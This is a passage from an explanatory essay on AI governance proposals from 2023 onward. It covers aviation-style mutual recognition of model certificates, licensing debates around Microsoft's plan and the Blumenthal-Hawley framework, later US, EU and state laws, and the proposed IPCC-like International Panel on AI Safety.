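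An equivalent for the state of registry is harder to find. An aircraft has one nationality, but a model can run in data centres in several countries at once, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The best candidate is probably the country that licenses the data centre, since its officials can inspect the site and order the operator to stop. If a French grid company sends its data to Norwood's model in Iowa, the model resembles a visiting aircraft, and France could rely on the American certificate. If Norwood instead installs a copy of the weights in a French data centre, this is more like the sale of an aircraft, and France would take over supervision of that copy.

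| Aviation | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | The finished AI system, with the model as its engine |
| Type certificate | Approval of a model or system after testing, from the developer's country |
| Certificate of airworthiness | Permission to run a particular copy |
| State of registry | The country that licenses the data centre where the copy runs |
| ICAO's minimum standards | Agreed tests and security rules |
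| Notified difference | Public notice that a country leaves out or changes one of the tests |
| ICAO audit | Outside review of a country's AI laws and its regulator |
| Denied landing right | A ban on buying access to the system or hosting it |

A country that distrusted a foreign certificate could ban its companies from using the system and its data centres from hosting it. It could also order internet providers to block access, which is the closest equivalent to closing an airspace, but users can get around such blocks fairly easily.

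### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how mutual recognition can fail. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and in the original version a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases the software had responded to false sensor data.

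China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March. On the same day the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Regulators had usually followed the manufacturer's country on such questions, but this time they did not. Britain and the EU closed their airspace to the aircraft on 12 March. Canada did the same the next day, and the United States grounded it a few hours later. ICAO did not order any of these actions and had no power to do so. Heffernan and Schwartz observe that individual states decide whether to ground an aircraft.

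The Convention allows such decisions. A state may temporarily close its airspace for public safety, as long as it treats the aircraft of all other states alike. The duty to recognise foreign certificates therefore did not stop anyone from acting quickly.

It later emerged that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. Trust was slow to return. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, but the EU's regulator made its own test flights and added some conditions before approving it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the 737 MAX again until January 2023.

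An AI regulator would depend on the developer at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing, since few outside experts in 2023 could have checked a developer's tests. If Norwood's model caused two large blackouts in a few months, other countries would probably not wait for the American agency to withdraw the certificate.

They might have more trouble enforcing a ban if Norwood has released the model's weights or a thief has copied them, because nobody has a list of the copies. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service in March 2019, and the authorities knew who operated each one. If customers can reach the model only through Norwood's servers, a ban would be easier to enforce than it was for the aircraft, because the company could cut off a whole country within minutes.

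### Accident records, updates and copies

Regulators could also act quickly in 2019 because they had good evidence. Satellite data showed within days that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. Flight recorders, for which ICAO sets the standards, then helped investigators establish the causes. Many of ICAO's other standards concern things engineers can measure, such as an aircraft's noise or whether its equipment warns the pilot of a collision. In 2023 nobody had a comparable record of accidents with highly capable AI models, and Microsoft thought that tests of dangerous capabilities needed more research. A foreign regulator would therefore have learned much less from a model's certificate than from a certificate of airworthiness.

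However, aviation did not start with a complete set of standards either. The delegates in Chicago agreed on the duty to recognise certificates in 1944, and ICAO adopted its first airworthiness standards only in 1949. Governments could begin with what they already know how to check, such as the physical security and cybersecurity of data centres, and add tests of the models later. Until then, mutual recognition would cover only security, and each country would have to judge for itself whether a foreign model was safe.

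Updates are a bigger difficulty. Manufacturers build the same type of airliner for decades and need approval for significant changes. An AI developer can change a model overnight, and customers can often train it further on their own examples. Somebody would have to decide which changes require a new certificate. The 737 MAX shows that this is hard even for aircraft. It was the latest version of a 1960s design, and the FAA had concentrated on what was new. ICAO's procedure would also need major changes to be fast enough for AI. A standard takes effect four months after it is adopted, which is longer than the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the panels need a good deal of time before adoption to draft it.

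Smith's comparison is weakest where it concerns borders. An aircraft has to enter a country's airspace and land at an airport, where officials can stop it, but they have no such chance with model weights, which Microsoft had called trivial to move abroad. AI can also do harm in a country without ever entering it. Microsoft later gave the example of someone in one country misusing a system from another to launch a cyberattack on a third. Banning a foreign model therefore doesn't protect a country's citizens from people elsewhere who use it to attack them.

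Countries' incentives also differ between aviation and AI. Nearly every country with an airline wants its aircraft to be allowed to land abroad, so it has a good reason to accept other countries' certificates. In 2023, only a few countries had companies that could build highly capable AI models. The rest would be asked to recognise foreign certificates with none of their own to offer in return, though they might value a say in the standards.

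ICAO has done less well when its members' interests conflict. The EU grew impatient with ICAO's slow progress on carbon emissions and set up an emissions trading scheme that would also apply to foreign airlines. ICAO then reached a compromise, but China and Russia refused to take part in the voluntary phase, which runs through 2026. Countries also tend to make their own security rules, especially since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States demands passenger data before a flight arrives and can turn away an airline that does not supply it, regardless of the Convention's rules on access. Heffernan and Schwartz consider ICAO effective in safety but not in trade or security, and any agreement on highly capable models would involve all three.

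### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and eleven co-authors offered the strongest reply to these objections in August 2023. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (ICAO's counterpart for shipping) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The co-authors included Heim and two Microsoft employees, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, but the report did not necessarily represent their employers' views.

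The IAIO would certify countries that had put the international standards into law and shown that they could enforce them. National regulators would continue to license and inspect the companies. Aviation works similarly, but the IAIO would combine ICAO's audits with the kind of official rating that the FAA gives. Certifying countries would also give one government a reason to trust another's certificates, which Smith's plan did not do.

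Another advantage of this division of labour is that states with leading AI companies would not have to let foreign inspectors study their most advanced models. They would be unlikely to allow this, because the inspectors might take the methods home. If a country lacked the staff to supervise AI companies, the IAIO could monitor them at the government's request, while the government kept the power to punish violations.

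As an illustration, Trager and colleagues sketched a standard under which each country would require three kinds of licence:

- a licence to develop and deploy any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP
- a licence for the company that trains such models, which would depend on its security and its past compliance
- a licence for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips.

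Norwood's training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be eight times the first threshold. Calder, its compute provider, could not rent machines to an unlicensed company and would have to account for all the specialised chips it bought. Most of this resembles Microsoft's May plan, but Microsoft had not proposed a separate licence for the developer.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on uncertified countries. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified.

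This last condition cleverly addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator takes political effort and may reduce trade, so each government would rather leave it to the others. If the restrictions are already part of every member's law, they apply automatically and a government has to make an effort to avoid them. In support of trade measures, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects. But they admit that the strict version would be harder to start, and that it could unravel if one of the largest markets left.

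The import rule looks very difficult to enforce. A customs officer can't tell from a car part whether the engineer who designed it used an uncertified model, and would have to rely on the importer's word. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and expect export controls would need to develop further.

The restrictions on chips are more convincing. Chips are physical goods from a highly concentrated industry, so controlling them involves a border crossing, which the aviation comparison otherwise lacks. The restrictions would make it harder for an uncertified country to train new models, but they would do less to stop it from running a stolen or openly released one because, as the report notes, using a model takes relatively little compute.

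Setting the standards could be contentious too. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have broadly similar interests in aviation safety, but Trager and colleagues thought their interests in AI were less similar. Some governments might see the IAIO as a chance to learn about their rivals' best companies. Choosing a good compute threshold also requires knowing how efficient the latest algorithms are, which the companies would rather keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggested that a state could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons, although other members might then be harder to persuade. They left open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, and thought a small group of countries could start it and admit others later. They wanted a global summit to set the milestones, and governments to agree on the basic structure within six months of the summit.

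The organisation would also have to be willing to refuse certification to a powerful country. The FAA could pressure Mexico because the United States is the world's largest market for air travel. If the IAIO found American supervision inadequate, its other members would have to give up many of the leading models and might lose access to American chips in retaliation. Governments did overrule the United States on the 737 MAX, but airlines had other aircraft to fly. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries depended on a single American model would find it much harder to overrule the United States.

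## September 2023: licensing before the Senate and its critics

On 8 September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman in May, announced a short framework for a US law on AI. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Smith testified on the framework before the same subcommittee on 12 September. The other witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

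### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office begins with licensing. An independent oversight body would supervise companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might help enforce the rules.

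The rest of the framework would let people sue AI companies for harm and would require those companies to disclose information about their models. It would also restrict exports of advanced models and hardware to countries such as China and Russia, and protect consumers and children.

The senators used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, and did not say whether a company would need a new licence for each model. In the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), mostly Stanford scholars, took the framework to require companies to get a licence before deploying such a model.

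### Smith's testimony

In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step". He supported the licensing regime and the independent body but noted that Congress still had many important details to settle. He also favoured replacing Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI. The senators only wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not cover AI. Smith did not comment on their proposal to let individuals sue.

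Smith mostly asked for additions to the framework. It did not include licences for data centres or attestation by federal contractors, and he proposed both again. He also hoped the senators would give more attention to the opportunities of AI, especially in public services.

Smith welcomed the framework's support for safety brakes, but the senators meant something different by the term. Under their version, a company would have to tell people when AI makes a decision about them and let them ask for a human review. Smith meant a way to shut down an AI system that controls a power grid, which a law that followed the senators' text would not have required.

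Smith's testimony mostly repeats the May paper, but with some significant changes. In May, Microsoft had suggested a compute threshold, to be replaced later by one based on capability, but Smith gave the Senate no threshold. He also dropped the idea that data centres might report large training runs, although developers might still have to announce theirs in advance.

Microsoft described the conditions of the model licence more tentatively in September than in May. It had said that deployments "will need to be controlled" and that monitoring after release "will be essential", but now said that controls "may be required" and monitoring "may also help". Smith also asked Congress to consider the effect on open-source models, which Microsoft had not mentioned when it set out the licence in May. For safety brakes, he placed the burden of proof on the company using a system, which would have to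 show that the system remains under human control. In the example of the imaginary developer Norwood, the grid company would have to show this, although it knows much less about the model than Norwood does.

On international rules, Smith reused the example of an aeroplane that can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. He called for mutual recognition but did not mention the G7 code or the new international agencies he had discussed in his Brussels speech.

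The changes generally made the plan less definite for developers. This may only be because Smith was commenting on an outline, which he praised for letting Congress learn before settling every detail. But neither Smith nor the senators had specified the threshold that determines which companies need a licence.

### The cost of a licence

Researchers had been arguing about licensing all summer. On 10 June, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) warned in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They expected this to harm safety as well as competition. Attackers can exploit the same flaw in thousands of applications if they all run on one model. A job candidate whom a model rates poorly may get no offers when many employers use it to screen applicants.

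Guha and colleagues added evidence from medicine, citing one study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion and another that found new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. But the drug figure covers all research and development, so it gives little indication of how much of the cost comes from the approval process.

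*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the most detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They suggested that the law could exempt any model trained with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP. Training above that level would have cost roughly $100 million or more in compute alone, so a company that could afford it could probably also afford the testing and legal fees. They also proposed subsidies for smaller developers and powers to stop dominant companies from abusing their position.

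This is a good answer as long as the threshold stays high. If the government lowered it to keep up with better algorithms, more small companies would need licences, and the fixed costs would become a serious barrier.

### Openly released models

Microsoft's conditions are especially hard to meet for developers who publish their weights, because they cannot monitor or recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, and said this might mean holding back open release until it seemed safe enough. For a risky model, the licence would therefore amount to a ban on open release.

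Kapoor and Narayanan thought such a ban could make AI less safe. They pointed to decades of experience in information security, where dealing with weaknesses openly has worked better than hiding them. Guha and colleagues also thought licensing could make it harder for users to expose harms, though they accepted that open access also helps people with bad intentions.

A high threshold would have exempted the open models of 2023 from licensing. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the developers of Falcon, one of the most capable of these models, trained it on 384 graphics processors for 60 days. If each chip performed a hundred trillion operations per second, training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the proposed threshold.

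However, Anderljung and colleagues noticed that someone could download an open model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute and train it further. They suggested minimum requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, these requirements could start at 10²⁴, in which case Norwood could not freely publish its model of 8 × 10²⁴. Closing this loophole therefore means regulating many of the open developers whom the high threshold was supposed to protect. Smith raised the problem of open-source models in the Senate but did not propose a solution.

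### What the agency would test

An agency that can refuse a licence needs a standard for doing so. A crash test works because engineers know what real crashes look like. But Guha and colleagues observed that nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it, so it is hard to decide what a test should imitate. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, saw similar difficulties with applying the US system for approving medicines to frontier models, because the product is hard to define and the risks are deeply uncertain.

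Research on biological weapons shows that tests of a model's dangers can mislead. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four possible pathogens and described further steps. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. An agency that looked only at the chatbots' answers might therefore refuse a licence to a model that was no more dangerous than Wikipedia.

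Anderljung and colleagues agreed that a capability is dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. But measuring that increase is harder than questioning a model, because the tester has to compare what people can do with and without it.

Licensing of AI already exists in medicine. Guha and colleagues point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024. These devices have narrow purposes, which makes them easier to test. Even so, the FDA has had to work out how to handle updates. It has explored letting the original approval cover limited changes that manufacturers describe in advance, but not changes such as use on a different group of patients. Its reviews are also slow by the standards of AI, with a median of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018.

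Anderljung and colleagues conceded that tests of dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. They wanted governments to invest in better tests and warned that hasty rules could lock in the wrong standards. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be too burdensome.

However, a licence to develop models could start with simpler conditions. The agency can check whether a company protects its weights from theft, assesses risks before training and keeps a register of safety incidents. The lack of good tests is therefore a stronger argument against a licence to deploy models than against a licence to develop them. A compute threshold does not replace such tests, because it determines only which models need a licence, not which should get one.

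### One agency or many

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a November 2023 policy brief from Stanford HAI, warned against an AI "super-regulator" because its responsibilities would overlap with those of the many agencies that already had powers over AI. The brief recommended that companies report harmful incidents and that outside auditors check companies' claims under government supervision. The government could then learn about the risks without hiring nearly as many experts.

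This objection applies more to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which includes licences for high-risk uses, than to Microsoft's plan. An agency that licensed only a few frontier models would overlap less with the FDA or the aviation authorities.

A single agency may also be easier for companies to capture. Guha and colleagues cited research linking political spending by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state licenses health-care occupations. Kapoor and Narayanan considered the campaign for AI licences itself a form of capture. They expected licensed companies to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

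Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry, regular rotation of posts and advice from independent experts. These measures would probably help when officials hope for a job at a company they regulate, but they would help less if only the leading companies understand the technology, because the agency would then depend on those companies for information. Microsoft had already offered to help governments define the threshold.

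Audits have a similar weakness, because companies often choose and pay their auditors. Guha and colleagues discuss stricter rules that would bar auditors from earning anything from the company beyond the audit fee, or from taking any payment from it at all. Auditors would still need training and an agreement on what they should check.

### Developers who ignore the law

A criminal can train a model without applying for a licence. The government could look for large training runs in data centres, but Kapoor and Narayanan expected such monitoring to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They thought licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

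A 44-fold drop in seven years means the cost halves about every fifteen months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost $1 million after eight and a half years. The delay would be shorter if the cost of language models fell faster. Even a few years could be valuable if governments and companies used them to secure their computers and prepare for pandemics.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might have to focus on how people use them and on protecting against dangerous uses. Both sides therefore agree that licensing works less well as costs fall. They disagree mainly about how soon that will happen and how much the delay is worth.

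There is some tension between the objections that licensing is unenforceable and that it would concentrate the industry. Both can be true if honest companies obey the law and others don't, which would be the worst outcome, with less competition and little protection. But this scenario assumes that the authorities rarely catch offenders. A licensing law at least lets them act against an unlicensed developer before its model has hurt anyone, while liability laws usually apply only afterwards.

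Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Guha and colleagues compared the problem to export controls, which companies may avoid by altering their products. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model offered to people in a country, wherever the developer is. That would give companies that want customers there a reason to comply, but not a hostile government. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* concluded, more moderately, that licences are not enough on their own, especially if they cover only the largest models.

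### Microsoft's interest in licensing

Several of the duties Microsoft proposed would have required little change from the company because it already met them. Microsoft described its internal AI standard as closely aligned with the NIST framework, so the attestation for federal contractors would mostly have burdened competitors. Smith told the Senate that leading cloud providers already screened accounts for fraud and abuse. Microsoft had also co-founded the coalition behind one of the main technologies for labelling AI-generated content.

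The licences would have burdened Microsoft more, because a regulator could have shut the data centres Azure's AI business depended on or delayed new OpenAI models. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have added audits and lawsuits. But licensing would probably also have brought Microsoft's data centres more customers and hindered its open-source competitors.

A company might support measures that benefit it for sincere or strategic reasons, so only its support for measures that burden it is good evidence of sincerity. Microsoft gave some evidence of this kind. Smith endorsed a framework that named GPT-4 and did not ask for an exemption. He also proposed a licence for data centres, which the senators had left out. If GPT-4 needed a licence, as Microsoft's May paper suggested, the company also went further than Anderljung and colleagues, who did not think the models of 2023 justified one.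 Horvitz's role in their paper proves little about Microsoft, because the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement by the author's employer.

But these costs were hypothetical, because Congress had no bill to vote on and supporting an outline committed Microsoft to very little. Smith did not say where the threshold should be or whether individuals should be able to sue. Microsoft's licensing plan also did not include subsidies for small developers or new powers against dominant companies, which would have been an obvious way to answer the charge of self-interest.

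The evidence from 2023 fits a mixture of motives. Microsoft probably did think that frontier models needed government oversight, and it preferred a form of oversight that it could easily accept. Its conduct after licensing lost political support is a better test of its motives, and by 2025 it was putting more emphasis on competitiveness. Its motives do not settle whether licensing is a good idea, because the problems with tests and with developers who ignore the law would be the same whoever proposed it.

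### Reporting and transparency instead of licences

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework did not become law. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal when it collected the text in September 2024 (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Senate leaders had already taken a different approach in May 2024, when a bipartisan group around the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a 31-page roadmap that did not propose a comprehensive AI law (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, 2024).

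On 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Smith's testimony, President Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies training very large models tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, which was the nearest the United States came to Microsoft's data-centre licence. But the order did not require companies to wait for permission, and the reporting duty gave officials no power to stop a release if a test result alarmed them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

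The EU's AI Act gives the authorities more power. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with compute above a set threshold poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model, but the Commission can later restrict it or order its withdrawal.

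American states began to pass laws on frontier models in 2025. These laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents.

| Measure | Models covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
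| EU AI Act, rules for systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In application since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers start a year later |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
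| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier models of large developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The largest models | Transparency and third-party audits | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 |

Norwood's training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below every numerical threshold for general-purpose models in the table, though only just below the European one. A developer above the thresholds has to do much of what Microsoft wanted from a licence holder, including risk assessment and incident reporting. But none of these measures requires a regulator's approval before release or a licence for the data centre.

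The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order calling for a single national framework, and a Senate Republican draft would write it into law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By June 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers had released a 269-page discussion draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, which would require frontier developers to report on their models and submit to outside audits (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*).

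DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which the draft defines as what a developer does before deployment. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws. It is unclear how much of them would survive.

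Under the draft, private auditors would examine models after training, and IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that no federal agency could veto a release. The draft is thus much closer to the audits that the Stanford brief recommended in 2023 than to the licences that Smith supported before the Senate. The administration had, however, begun its own push to vet new models.

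## October 2023: Suleyman and Schmidt's panel modelled on the IPCC

On 19 October 2023, five weeks after Smith asked the Senate for licences, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in a Financial Times article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023). The panel would have no power to license or forbid anything. Eight days later, the Carnegie Endowment published a seven-author summary of the proposal.

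This was not a Microsoft proposal, since Suleyman was still running Inflection AI. Microsoft and Schmidt had both invested in that company in June 2023, but neither text mentions Microsoft, and none of the seven authors worked at Microsoft.

### What IPAIS would do

Suleyman and Schmidt thought that lawmakers did not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it. They wanted an expert body to report regularly and impartially to governments on which models exist, what they can do, what risks they pose, who is using them and where, and what models might be able to do in three years.

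Computer scientists and other researchers would run the panel, not diplomats or political appointees. They would gather existing evidence and track technical and policy solutions, but would not do primary research or propose policies. Suleyman and Schmidt expected this to keep the panel cheap and avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role.

The article warns against "over-regulating", but a month earlier Suleyman had told Fortune (2023) that he wanted new international oversight institutions, and that letting an AI system improve itself should perhaps require a licence, as handling anthrax does. IPAIS was meant as an achievable next step. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* reported that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel "to oversee AI", which suggests more power than they proposed to give it.

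The Carnegie text, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, added five authors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic. The others were Ian Bremmer, who runs a political-risk consultancy, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and the historian Philip Zelikow. They set out seven design principles:

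1. **Global engagement:** experts from around the world take part, so that governments and companies everywhere trust the results.
2. **Science-led and expert-driven:** people from companies, universities, government and civil society produce analyses free of commercial bias.
3. **Focused:** the panel deals only with safety and security.
4. **Impartial:** it protects companies' intellectual property, so that they are willing to share detailed information.
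5. **Minimal entanglement with politics:** it avoids acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority.
6. **Internationally recognised benchmarks:** it develops better ways to measure progress in AI.
7. **Independent:** it has stable funding that leaves it free to reach its own conclusions.

Suleyman and colleagues deliberately proposed a panel without regulatory power, hoping it would influence decisions because people respected it. A company may hesitate to show its test results to a body that can use them to block a product, and a government may not want to join one that can overrule it. They left some room for growth, writing that IPAIS would be purely fact-finding "initially" and could pave the way for further cooperation.

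The two texts differ slightly on research. The article rules out primary research, but the summary says IPAIS would help produce indicators of progress where none exist. Designing a benchmark is research, because it involves writing the tasks, running the models and checking that the scores are valid. Designing benchmarks could also draw the panel into politics. Microsoft wanted to license models above a capability threshold but had no agreed tests for whether a model had crossed it. If IPAIS supplied the tests and a government wrote them into law, the panel's choice of benchmark would help decide which companies needed a licence.

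Suleyman and colleagues left for further discussion how the panel would be funded and governed and how it would win broad international support. These are among the hardest questions in setting up an international organisation.

### How the IPCC works

Scientists worried about global warming met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. Their work led to the creation of the IPCC in 1988, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* (Pouget, 2024). The IPCC has 195 member governments.

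For each assessment, the governments first agree on an outline. They and observer organisations then nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors. The IPCC does not pay the authors, who work in three groups covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit climate change. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed studies.

Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must respond to every comment. For the 2021 physical science report, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 studies and responded to over 78,000 comments.

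In the last stage, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors and must agree on every sentence, which took nearly two weeks in 2021. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the longer underlying report, which governments accept as a whole. A full cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

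This procedure makes it hard for a government to go to a climate conference and dispute findings that its own delegates have approved. But it also lets governments weaken the text. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

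| | IPCC | IPAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess climate science, impacts and possible responses | Assess AI capabilities, risks and likely progress; follow possible responses |
| Own research | None | None in the article; the summary adds help with missing indicators |
| Members | 195 governments | A "broad international membership", not specified further |
| Authors | Unpaid experts, nominated by governments and observer organisations | Experts, including some from companies; no selection procedure |
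| Evidence | Mainly peer-reviewed studies | Public information and whatever companies share |
| Role of governments | Agree the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | None in the drafting |
| Interval | Five to seven years | "Regular", not specified further |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

IPAIS would keep the IPCC's task but drop the intergovernmental procedure. Suleyman and Schmidt praised the IPCC for its independence without mentioning that governments approve its most widely read text. Their panel would be faster and could be blunter, but a government that disliked a finding could simply ignore it, since its delegates would never have agreed to it.

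How much this matters depends on who uses the report. A regulator who wants to know whether a new model can help build a weapon needs a quick and honest answer, and the approval of 195 governments adds little to that answer. Governments negotiating a treaty, however, need a description of the problem that none of them disputes.

### The evidence inside companies

Much of the best evidence on frontier AI models belongs to the companies that build them, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN set up in 2025, reported that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models that year. It also found that the companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share.

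Suleyman and Schmidt saw this problem. They hoped a trusted body would create expectations about what companies should disclose, even before any law required disclosure. If a company refused to share information, the panel would rely on public information instead.

A company could also share results selectively. Suppose that Norwood, the imaginary developer, runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities and gives the panel only the eight reassuring results. The panel has no power to demand the other two and may not know they exist. It would be worse off than with no access, because its reputation would lend credibility to incomplete evidence.

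Protecting trade secrets would also make the panel's work harder to check. Anyone with enough expertise can look up a study that the IPCC cites. If IPAIS based a conclusion on confidential data, outside scientists would have to trust the panel without seeing that data.

Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect information from companies and remove or combine sensitive details before passing it on. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, seemed well placed to do this. Companies might cooperate if the law required some reporting and protected them from certain consequences of what they disclosed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued three days after the IPAIS summary, included a reporting duty of this kind. An international panel without regulatory power would benefit from such national rules, but governments would still have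 to agree to share the information.

### One panel or two

An IPCC cycle is far too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, task length would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle. Even in the twelve months between annual reports, it would grow three- to eightfold.

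Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could do everything that people wanted from a scientific assessment of AI. Their paper came out of a workshop in July 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute organised. They saw several conflicts:

- Including more countries wins support but slows the work.
- A narrow focus on advanced AI allows more depth, but many governments care more about jobs, access to the technology or its benefits.
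- Peer review improves reliability but excludes much of the newest evidence.
- Governments are more likely to act on a text they helped to write, but they may also water it down.

They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI and have full editorial control. IPAIS closely resembles the second proposal, so on this view it was a reasonable idea, but the UN report was needed too.

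Under a division of labour, the two reports could contradict each other, and a government could quote whichever suited it. Pouget and colleagues wanted the organisers to share some advisers and hold joint events, but warned against tying the reports so closely that a delay or dispute in one would hold up the other.

### The International AI Safety Report

On 26 October 2023, a week after the Financial Times article, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed an expert report on the state of AI science. He too cited the IPCC. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit backed the plan in early November, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, became the report's chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

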